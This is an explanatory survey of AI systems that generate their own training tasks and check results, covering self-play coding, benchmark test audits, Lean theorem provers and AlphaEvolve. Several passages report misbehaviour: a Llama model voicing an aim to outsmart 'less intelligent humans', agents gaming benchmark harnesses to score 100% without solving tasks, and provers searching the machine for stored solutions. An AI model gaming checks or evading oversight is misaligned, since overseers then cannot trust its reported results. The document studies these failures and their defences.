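The headline result concerns Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model specialised in code. Its combined average on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected tasks, but the two had started from different base models. Zhao and colleagues also give scores that allow comparisons from the same starting point:

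| Starting model | Before | After Absolute Zero | Best result with human-selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Self-set tasks worked better in the first case and slightly worse in the other two. That is still a strong result for a method that uses no human-written training tasks, although all three models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. Larger models gained more. The coder versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively.

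The proposer's reward contributed little of this gain. When the researchers trained only the solver and used the proposer with a prompt alone, the average for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the sample of earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8, perhaps because the new tasks became less varied. The Llama model also occasionally produced alarming reasoning, including a stated aim of outsmarting machines and "less intelligent humans", and the researchers call for continued human oversight of such training.

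### Self-play on software repositories

Professional programmers mostly change existing software, so developers also train coding agents on whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a project. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) list DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Devstral among the open models trained extensively on software tasks. Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model received a written description of each problem and edited the repository with ordinary programming tools. Its reward depended on whether previously failing tests now passed and other tests still passed.

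Such tasks take work to prepare. SWE-Gym, a manually curated collection, has about 2,400 tasks from 11 projects. SWE-smith, which creates bugs automatically, has 50,000 from 128 projects. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to do without prepared tasks. Their system, Self-play SWE-RL, starts with only a repository and the software needed to run it. One model learns both to insert bugs and to repair them.

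As the injector, the model explores the repository, works out how to run its tests and introduces a bug, either by removing substantial pieces of code or by undoing past changes. It then removes or weakens some of the tests that reveal the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the chosen tests passed before the bug was introduced, that enough of them fail afterwards and that the weakened tests hide some of the damage. The checks also restore each changed file in turn to confirm that each one contributes to the bug.

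The same model, acting as the solver, receives the broken repository and the missing tests, which define what the repair must achieve. The system restores the original test files before scoring the repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix, which adds the kinds of mistakes programmers make while working.

The solver receives +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on the share s of eight repair attempts that succeed:

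- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks,
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

This rewards difficult bugs, but a bug that is too difficult risks eight failures in a row. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a valid bug earns on average

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8.

The last term is the penalty for eight failures multiplied by their probability. The average is highest at p ≈ 0.26, close to Wei and colleagues' value of around 0.2.

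An early version of Code World Model trained with this self-play method improved over the starting model by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems screened by people, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a baseline trained from the same model, with the same repositories and settings, but using human-written problem descriptions and tests. It did so even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and the self-play tasks did not. The gains are well above the measurement noise of about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

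As in Absolute Zero, the difficulty reward made almost no difference. A reward that checked only whether a bug was valid worked nearly as well, probably because eight attempts give a noisy estimate of difficulty. The instructions for making bugs mattered more. When the researchers simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes. Training the solver on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than generating new ones during training.

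Wei and colleagues point out that a capable task-setter can keep the solver at the ideal success rate with tasks that teach nothing general. Chess doesn't have this weakness, because each player gains by finding better moves, so long self-play produces strong play. In arithmetic, however, a task-setter could set longer and longer multiplications and nothing else. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the tasks on varied, real repositories and stopping before the task-setter drifts far from its original instructions.

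### Drift and missing signals in 2026

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift in experiments on shorter programs. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to insert and repair bugs, then tested it on bugs from four sources, including human programmers and other language models. The model got better at repairing human-made bugs early in training and later got worse, while it kept improving on the bugs it made itself. Tests can show that an edit breaks a program, but not whether a programmer would make that mistake.

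The remedy uses 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source as the evaluation. The injector gets extra reward for bugs that resemble them, and the solver trains on some of them directly. The average repair rate rose from about 29% with ordinary self-play to 36%. Most of the gain was on bugs from language models, where the rate doubled from about 11% to 22%. On bugs involving human programmers, it rose by only 3.4 percentage points. The method corrects the drift by giving up some of the independence from outside examples that made self-play attractive.

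Self-made tasks can also be too hard to learn from. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each of 63 generated repair tasks four times. It failed every attempt on 47 tasks and succeeded on every attempt on three, so GRPO could learn only from the 13 tasks with mixed results. A stronger teacher model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the student on the teacher's checked repairs, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that the student could now solve some of the time.

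They compared SWE-growth with their own version of Self-play SWE-RL, using Qwen3-Coder-30B and 101 starting problems. On SWE-bench Pro, self-play without a teacher raised the score from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. Adding the teacher's repairs to ordinary self-play gave 29.9%, and the full SWE-growth method gave 31.7%, a larger gain that came partly from distillation. Self-play alone gained much less than the 7.8 points at Meta, but the model, the number of starting problems and the implementation all differed.

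### Audits of software tests

All these repository systems treat a passing test suite as proof of a correct repair. Several audits of SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub problems, cast doubt on this, and *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews their results. In one audit, 93 developers examined 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. The organisers discarded 68.3% of the tasks for various faults and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. A year later, another audit found that 26 of those 500 (5.2%) still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. The 5.2% is a share of tasks, so it does not measure how often wrong repairs pass.

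Even a rare fault can do great harm in training, because a model that discovers the fault gets rewarded each time it uses it and learns to use it more. Auditors also showed that an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by exploiting weaknesses in how the benchmarks were run. Better tests alone would not prevent this, so developers also have to isolate the scoring process from the agent.

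More tests reduce ordinary false acceptance, as CodeContests showed. But AlphaCode's developers needed 30 correct solutions to validate each new input, and a newly invented task has no known correct solutions. Hidden tests stop a model from writing a program that fits only the examples it was given, but they do not help if they omit the same cases as the visible tests. Program B would still pass any number of hidden tests if none included a list with a repeated value.

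### Verifiers written by agents

A coding agent could instead write a separate verifier for each task. This is the aim of Veritas, developed mainly at ByteDance. The agent sees the task and its starting environment, but no reference solution and none of the attempts that the verifier will later judge. Veritas adds three kinds of help:

- a list of the evidence that the verifier will be able to inspect,
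- a library of 19,603 rules for fields such as finance and law, for requirements that a task leaves unstated,
- nine principles for writing checks, such as judging the outcome and not the method.

Zhang and colleagues compared the verifiers' decisions with those of official benchmark verifiers, after removing tasks on which the official ones seemed unreliable. They used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

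κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The researchers counted a missing verdict as an error. When all of them ran on GLM-5.2, Veritas scored higher than each of seven ordinary agent programs on all four benchmarks with executable checks. It reached 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, against 0.69 for the best alternative, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, against 0.39. If half of all attempts were correct and the verifier passed half of them, a kappa of 0.72 would mean the wrong verdict on 14% of attempts. With GPT-5.6-sol as the underlying model, OpenAI's Codex program did better than Veritas on all three executable benchmarks where they were compared.

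Most of the mistakes were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from Veritas accepted 45% of the reference solutions. A training loop using them would lose more than half of its correct examples. If it lost mainly difficult or unusual solutions, the remaining data would be skewed, as happened with Meta's strict filter for Llama 3. Adding information can make this worse. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, removing the nine principles while keeping the other two aids cut kappa from 0.79 to 0.25, because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts.

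Zhang and colleagues have not yet used these verifiers to train a model. Most of their test cases were artificial, such as a correct repair with one line missing, and a real agent's mistakes may be harder to detect. They did use a loop to improve Veritas itself, testing one change per round and keeping it only if agreement with the official verdicts rose on a separate set of tasks. They kept changes from only four of 32 rounds. The loop also needed existing, trusted verifiers to judge each change, although Veritas is meant for tasks that have none.

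## Reported systems that learn to prove theorems from checked proofs

Mathematics has a trusted verifier that works on any problem someone can state formally. Once a mathematician has written a theorem in Lean, the computer can accept or reject every proposed proof of it, with no tests to choose and no stored answer. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
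  simp
```

The first line names the theorem and states that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The second line proves it with a single tactic, a command that carries out a step of reasoning. This tactic, `simp`, simplifies the claim using facts already in Lean's library and produces a detailed proof. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, then checks that proof against the statement and should reject it if a bug in the tactic made it faulty. The proof covers every value of n, including those a test suite would not try.

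Accepted proofs make unusually clean training data because they are all correct, even when the prover rarely succeeds. Lean checks the whole argument, so unlike in STaR, bad reasoning cannot pass by reaching the right answer. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, relies on the same kind of guarantee. Rejected proofs are useful too, because Lean returns error messages and the remaining goals. However, Lean does not check whether a theorem is interesting.

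### The first provers built on language models

In 2020, Polu and Sutskever at OpenAI showed with their system GPT-f that a language model could write formal proofs as text for a checker to verify. The main obstacle was a shortage of examples, because people had written few formal proofs compared with ordinary text or code.

In 2022 Polu and colleagues introduced statement curriculum learning, a form of expert iteration that uses a proof checker as the filter. It needs formal statements but not their proofs. The prover attempts statements of varying difficulty, and the proofs that pass the checker are used to train the next prover. The improved prover can then solve harder statements, and those proofs become training data for another round. The statements don't have to be ranked in advance because the prover solves the easier ones first. The loop stalls when every remaining statement is too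 hard, so later developers looked for ways to keep supplying problems slightly harder than those the prover could already solve.

### AlphaProof: translating a million problems

Google DeepMind took its problems from ordinary mathematics, which offers far more of them than Lean's own library. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting system, AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's combination of search and learning to proofs. The main loop works as follows:

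1. A version of DeepMind's Gemini model, fine-tuned for autoformalization, translates problems into Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) puts the number of original problems at about one million. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a total of 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each problem.
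2. A network with 3 billion parameters learns from 300,000 steps in existing human proofs. Each example pairs a proof state, which lists what remains to be shown, with the tactic that a person used next.
3. The network proposes tactics for a new statement, and a tree search explores where they lead. Lean applies each tactic and returns the new proof state. Half of the attempts try to disprove the statement instead of proving it.
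4. Successful proofs and disproofs train the network, which then guides the next searches.

According to the supplementary tables by Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof chose what to attempt next by giving statements classed as "interesting" a weight of 1, undecided statements 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001 and disproved ones zero. A first attempt used 250 search simulations, and each failure raised the limit by 17%, up to 16,000. A statement therefore received the largest search only after about 27 failed attempts. Human examples made up 10% of the training data during this stage.

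Trying to disprove statements helps because many translation errors make a statement false. A prover that could only look for proofs would keep searching for one that does not exist, while a disproof removes the bad statement and supplies a valid training example. A provable mistranslation also does little harm to training, because its proof is still correct Lean. AlphaProof could therefore learn from tens of millions of machine translations that nobody had checked by hand. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems manually because the exact question mattered there.

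AlphaProof ran a second training loop while trying to solve the hardest problems. It generated millions of variants of a single problem and trained on the ones it could prove or disprove. A variant might restrict a claim to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit, according to examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli that Rute (2024) relayed on a forum for Lean users. Such cases are often easier, and a proof of one may contain an idea that works for the full problem.

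At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem in the contest. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the one geometry problem, and their combined score of 28 out of 42 was at the silver-medal level. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

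Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on past IMO problems with different amounts of computation, measured in time on one TPU, Google's specialised AI chip.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
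| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The system in the last row used 1,000 times as much computing as the one in the second. Its algebra score was almost 20 percentage points higher, but its combinatorics score was only about 7 points higher. The figures do not separate the benefits of training on variants and of more computing, because no row gives results for 50 days of search alone.

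### Conjecturing new theorems

Dong and Ma (2025) observe in *STP* that expert iteration on a fixed set of statements quickly plateaus because the prover finds too few correct proofs of the remaining statements. Their self-play theorem prover uses one model both as a conjecturer, which proposes new theorems, and as a prover, which tries to prove them. Absolute Zero similarly uses one model in two roles for programs. Dong and Ma took the idea from mathematicians, who often invent variants of known results as exercises.

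Training steers the conjecturer towards theorems that the current prover can barely prove, for the same reason that Absolute Zero rewards difficult but solvable tasks. These theorems get harder as the prover improves, so the supply of problems need not run out.

Lean guarantees that the resulting proofs are correct, but a model learns very little from a correct proof of a pointless variation. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to cluster on particular topics even when the starting statements are diverse, and its constantly changing training data can make learning unstable. The clustering resembles the drift that Choi and colleagues saw when a model invented its own software bugs.

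*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) examines when such a loop can expand the set of theorems a prover can prove. Most earlier theory of self-play concerns opponents in a game, whereas a conjecturer and a prover cooperate. The framework represents theorems as points in a network and links two theorems if every prover in a given class succeeds on both at similar rates. This suggests that barely provable conjectures are useful because they can serve as intermediate steps between theorems the prover can already prove and harder ones with no direct link to them.

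A conjecturing loop can also run without training the model. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a model that generates conjectures, proves them in Lean and learns from earlier proofs by reading them in its context. The loop rediscovered a research-level theorem. Its developers say the conjectures still need to be deeper and reach less explored areas of mathematics.

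### Splitting a hard theorem into subgoals

Another way to get useful problems is to break up a theorem that the prover cannot yet solve. In Lean, the word `sorry` marks a missing proof. A model can therefore write a plan and leave the individual steps for later, as in this sketch of a proof that n² + n is always even:

```
theorem even_sum (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * n + n := by
  have step1 : n * n + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
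  have step2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  rw [step1]
  exact step2
```

Lean can confirm that the two steps, if true, are enough to prove the theorem. The prover can then work on each step separately.

Proving the steps of a proof separately can save a great deal of sampling. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. Working on the steps separately takes about two tries each, or 20 short attempts in all. The saving depends on a good plan, since no amount of sampling will prove a false step.

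To train DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), DeepSeek used a general model, DeepSeek-V3, to plan proofs and a smaller prover to fill in the missing steps. The developers joined the completed steps into full proofs, trained the new model on them, and then applied reinforcement learning.

Lin, Tang and colleagues took a related approach in *Goedel-Prover-V2* the same year. They generated synthetic problems of increasing difficulty, including subgoals from failed proofs, so that theorems the prover could not yet prove still supplied easier problems for training. They also trained the prover to correct its own proofs using Lean's error messages.

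### OProver: a prover, a proof collection and a memory

Self-correction is central to David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues' *OProver* (2026), from the research community M-A-P. The project trained two provers, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and kept the results of each round in several forms:

1. The prover attempts theorems from a large pool. Before each attempt, it reads similar checked proofs from a retrieval memory, a searchable store of earlier work.
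2. If Lean rejects a proof, the prover reads its latest attempt and the error messages and tries again.
3. Newly accepted proofs join both the permanent proof collection and the retrieval memory.
4. The developers turn sequences of revisions into fine-tuning examples. Each one shows the model a theorem, some retrieved proofs, a failed attempt and Lean's feedback, and the model learns to write the next attempt.
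5. Theorems that the prover solves only some of the time supply the tasks for reinforcement learning.

The collection grew to 1.77 million statements and 6.86 million checked proofs. On miniF2F, an older set of 244 high-school competition problems, the 8B prover improved from 79.5% to 86.2%, 87.0% and then 91.8% over three rounds. The 32B prover improved from 84.7% to 88.1% and then 93.3% over two rounds. These are pass@32 scores, and each of the 32 attempts can include several revisions.

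Each round changed the proof collection, the retrieval memory and the model's weights together. The developers did not compare this with equally long training on a fixed collection, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from feeding new proofs back.

In tests of the finished system on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, removing Lean's feedback cut the 32B prover's score from 11.3% to 7.0%. Removing the retrieved proofs as well cut it to 5.9%. But removing feedback also reduced the number of proofs the model could submit. A fairer comparison fixed the total number of submissions and varied how many were revisions. On four of the five benchmarks, sequences of 16 submissions worked best once the budget was large enough. On PutnamBench, with 256 submissions per problem, 32 sequences of eight solved 11.3%, compared with 10.7% for 16 sequences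 of 16. Revision therefore helps, but very hard problems also benefit from more fresh starts.

### General models that revise their proofs

During 2026, general models overtook these specially trained provers by working on each problem for much longer and making heavy use of Lean's feedback. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus was an early example. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the AlphaProof Nexus agents resolved nine open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The full system combines evolutionary search over partial proofs with parallel provers, language-model raters and AlphaProof. A much simpler version, in which one model alternates between writing and checking, eventually solved the same nine problems, but at greater cost on the hardest ones.

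*OEIS Open* (2026) tested general models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of the same conjectures, or 9%, at a similar cost. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the surrounding software, because the systems used different models.

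In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared different software running the same underlying models. Their system, h1, gives a general model a Lean file and tools but no fixed strategy. The model can edit the proof, search Lean's mathematical library (Mathlib) and test small pieces of code. Lean checks the file after every edit and reports errors and unfinished goals. When the model submits a proof, a separate validator compares it with the original statement.

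If the validator rejects the proof, a second call to a language model summarises which parts compiled, which approaches failed and which existing theorems looked useful. The next attempt starts from this summary and the current file. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, adding these summaries raised the number of PutnamBench problems solved from 554 to 598. Accepted attempts needed up to 1,123 summaries or 95 hours of active work.

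The summaries can also pass on mistakes. Moalla and colleagues saw the summarising model present the prover's unverified claims as fact, or endorse its decision to give up. They therefore instructed it to state only the file's contents and Lean's feedback as fact, and to attribute any other claim to the prover. Lean checks the final proof, but a false claim in the summary can waste hours of search.

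With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in one run each, at an average cost of $9.17. It solved the last two after eight further attempts at each, using updated versions of the benchmark's statements. One of the two had been corrected since the first run.

### Comparing provers at matched models and cost

One attempt can mean a single short answer or days of revision, so Moalla and colleagues compared systems by the price of the text their models read and wrote, not by the number of attempts. The table includes three other benchmarks. FATE-X has 100 algebra problems at or beyond doctoral-exam level, FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at a similar level, and the Erdős set has five open problems.

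| Task and shared model | h1 | Other system |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.6% at $0.46 per problem, rising to 89.0% at $1.08 | Goedel-Architect: 75.6% at $0.44 |
| PutnamBench, GPT-5.5 | 99.7% at $9.17 per problem | Humanfia: 99.7% at $44.60 |
| 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash, $20 limit | 69 solved | AxProverBase: 18 solved |
| FATE-X, Claude Opus 4.8 | 83 solved | Claude Code: 63 solved, or 73 with h1's Lean tools |
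| FormalQualBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 solved at $43.92 per success | MerLean: 10 solved at $118.35 |
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% of attempts at $121 per success | Full AlphaProof Nexus: 76% at $317 |

Goedel-Architect, MerLean and the full AlphaProof Nexus prescribe how to divide or plan the work. At similar cost, h1 often did as well without a prescribed plan. Humanfia, AxProverBase and Claude Code are simpler loops, and the large differences among them show that tools and context handling still matter. For instance, AxProverBase rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback, while h1 makes small edits and gets immediate feedback on each.

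The Erdős comparison leaves out a sixth problem, number 125, which the full AlphaProof Nexus solved in half of its attempts. All 16 of h1's attempts at it failed because Lean ran out of time. With that problem included, the two systems had nearly the same success rate per attempt, 68.75% for h1 and 71.67% for AlphaProof Nexus. The costs are less certain than the proof counts because the systems' developers did not all measure costs the same way.

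Ganguly and colleagues' system, Eureka, also solved 670 PutnamBench problems, using an open general model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with no additional training. They estimate that each problem cost $0.17 on average at the model developer's off-peak prices, including failed runs. Eureka is a public research service that writes proofs. If a run fails, it starts a new conversation from the saved file, the model's notes and any report from the validator.

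Across eight benchmarks, the first run proved 83.4% of entries, and restarts raised the total to 94.2%. On three recent sets of competition problems, restarts raised the total from 5 to 22 out of 24. Restarts also gave the model more attempts, and Ganguly and colleagues did not compare restarted runs with fresh runs of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the saved work. Many of the remaining failures involved mathematics missing from Lean's library. In a set of problems about random processes, Eureka proved 97.4% of the targets that used existing or shared definitions but 72.3% of those that had to assume properties of missing objects.

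h1 and Eureka use checked work in the next attempt at the same problem, but they don't change the model's weights. Developers could still save the proofs and use them to train a later model. OProver trains on its proofs, so it can improve on other theorems. The newer systems get most of their general ability from whichever model they use. On 100 formalized research problems with known solutions, h1 reached 66 proofs with a limit of $25 per problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with a limit below $9 using GPT-5.6 Sol and the same surrounding software.

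### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, and small differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics can cause mistakes in translation. Suppose that a translator writes the familiar rule a − b + b = a for natural numbers:

```
theorem sub_then_add (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a
```

Natural numbers in Lean cannot be negative, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and (2 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 2. A translation that states (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false. Other translation mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. If a translator accidentally assumes that a natural number is less than zero, any conclusion follows, because no such number exists.

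Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets marked as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of research problems written in Lean. h1 settled eight, two of them only after the researchers corrected the statements. It also disproved several statements that did not match the original mathematics.

One of these was a version of the Poincaré conjecture about smooth four-dimensional spaces. The formal statement lacked the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two distinct points to have non-overlapping neighborhoods. The statement therefore covered spaces that the conjecture excludes, and some of them were counterexamples. The disproof was correct for the formal statement but did not settle the conjecture.

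Other errors included two graph problems that counted a network's edges when the original question concerned its vertices. Some statements let the prover fill in the answer, so a request for the largest possible value could become the claim that the largest value equals itself. The kernel would accept a proof of that claim even though the problem had not been solved.

Looking for disproofs catches many false translations, including faulty program specifications. Eureka refuted ten claims about programs, including a specification that lacked a necessary condition. But this method cannot catch a mistranslation that is true, such as a weaker or trivial version of a theorem, because it will receive a valid proof.

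A person or a model therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original. People can do this for a few important problems, as DeepMind did for the IMO. For larger collections, developers use models that specialise in faithful translation. OProver, for example, used CriticLean to translate informal problems. CriticLean's training includes feedback from a model that criticises translations, but this critic can misjudge them in ways that Lean does not catch. In a large set of machine-translated problems, most errors are therefore in the statements rather than the proofs.

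Validators such as SafeVerify and Comparator check that a Lean file proves the statement it was supposed to prove, because a file can compile without doing so. The file may contain `sorry`, change the theorem or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. SafeVerify, which h1 uses, compares the submission with a protected copy of the original statement and allows only standard axioms. It then rechecks the new proofs with the kernel. Comparator, which Eureka uses, performs similar checks in isolated copies of the project. Neither tool can check whether the original statement was a good translation.

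The tools around the kernel also have weaknesses. One Lean tactic can run compiled code and accept the result without a kernel check. Moalla and colleagues removed 35 accepted proofs from their runs of AxProverBase because the proofs relied on this tactic, and SafeVerify rejects such proofs automatically. Validators also have to trust the library files that a proof imports. In some runs, the model used its Lean tools to search the computer for stored solutions. Its isolated environment contained none, and the researchers began telling the model so to discourage these searches. Tool failures can also block correct proofs, for example when Lean times out before it finishes checking one.

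## Reported systems that feed selected programs back into search

h1 and Eureka carry a single unfinished proof from one attempt to the next. Archive search keeps many candidates and can build on any of them, as the full AlphaProof Nexus system does with partial proofs. It works best when the filter gives a score, such as a program's running time, because small improvements then show up long before the problem is solved. Developers usually call a scoring filter an evaluator. In most of these systems the model's weights stay fixed, and one round has four steps:

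1. A selection rule chooses one or more parents from the archive.
2. A language model reads the problem, the parents and their scores, and writes a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. The archive stores the new version with its score, unless it fails some minimum check.

The simplest alternative to reusing earlier solutions is best-of-N, which draws N independent solutions and submits the best. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that starting from an earlier solution effectively lengthens the attempt, so the model can build more complex solutions than it could write in one go.

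### Choosing parents

A search that always starts from the best candidate can get stuck on small variations of one idea, so archives are designed to preserve variety as well as high scores. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two standard techniques for this. An island model runs several populations that mostly evolve separately, and MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best program in each group. *Kernel-Smith* (2026), a system for writing fast GPU code, gives the model examples of both top-scoring and more unusual programs from its archive.

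The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, uses an explicit formula. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give each agent in the archive the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the agent's benchmark score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of working agents already derived from it (its children). The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. Suppose that the archive holds three agents:

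| Agent | Score | Children | Score factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 17% |

Agent A has the best score, but B is now the most likely parent because the search has already tried four changes to A. Without those four children, A's chance of being chosen would have been 73%. Even C has about a one-in-six chance, which is useful if its code contains a good idea that needs another change before it improves the score.

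### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, an early system that feeds selected programs back into search. Its language model wrote single functions in code, which led to new, provably correct results on an open problem. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that can change whole codebases.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. Two versions of Gemini then propose changes to the program. Flash, which is faster, produces many ideas, and Pro, which is more capable, produces fewer but stronger ones. The evaluator checks, runs and scores each program, and a database determines which programs appear in later prompts.

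The evolving program is often a search procedure rather than the answer. AlphaEvolve, for example, changed an optimisation program that looked for better matrix multiplication algorithms. After 15 changes, that program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's 1969 method applied twice.

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was on the kissing number problem, the problem of finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found a record arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. Anyone can check the arrangement without knowing how the system found it.

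Some problems need one evaluator for the search and a stricter one for the final answer. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for upper bounds on omega, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. Each proposed program ran for about five hours on one GPU and returned a bound. The researchers then converted the best solution to exact fractions and recalculated its bound, so that rounding errors could not make it look better than it was.

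People still do much of the work of defining a good score. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. These often became clear only after the first results.

The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

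### Savings in Google's own systems

AlphaEvolve has also improved the systems that Google uses to train Gemini, the model that generates AlphaEvolve's candidates. The main target was a kernel, which in this context means a heavily used routine that runs on an AI chip (Lean's kernel is unrelated). Google DeepMind's 2025 account gives these figures:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
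| A matrix-multiplication kernel used in Gemini | 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% |
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
| FlashAttention, a common kernel in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |

The two Gemini figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so AlphaEvolve could have shortened training by at most about 5% by speeding it up.

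The scheduling figure is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because Google had used the new rule in production for more than a year. However, all the figures come from the developer, and engineers might have found some of the same savings without AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind estimates that the system cuts kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and that one of its circuit designs is part of the next generation. It also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, which had previously taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it cut the extra data written to storage by 20%.

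These feedback effects are real, but they mainly make the next generator cheaper to train. A 1% saving makes Gemini more capable only if Google uses it to improve the model, for example through further training. Neither account measures whether a Gemini model trained with the faster kernel helped AlphaEvolve find larger savings.

### Training the model during the search

TTT-Discover, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, combines an archive with reinforcement learning. It trains an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on attempts at a single problem while the search is running. It generates 512 candidates in each of 50 steps, and a full run of 25,600 candidates costs about $500. AlphaProof applied the same idea earlier by training on variants of a hard theorem.

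The system selects the stored solution s with the highest value of

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Here Q(s) is the best score of any solution derived directly from s, or the score of s itself if the search has not yet used s as a parent. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, n(s) counts how often the search has started from s or its descendants, T is the total number of starts, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Using the best score instead of the average makes sense because the search needs only one excellent solution.

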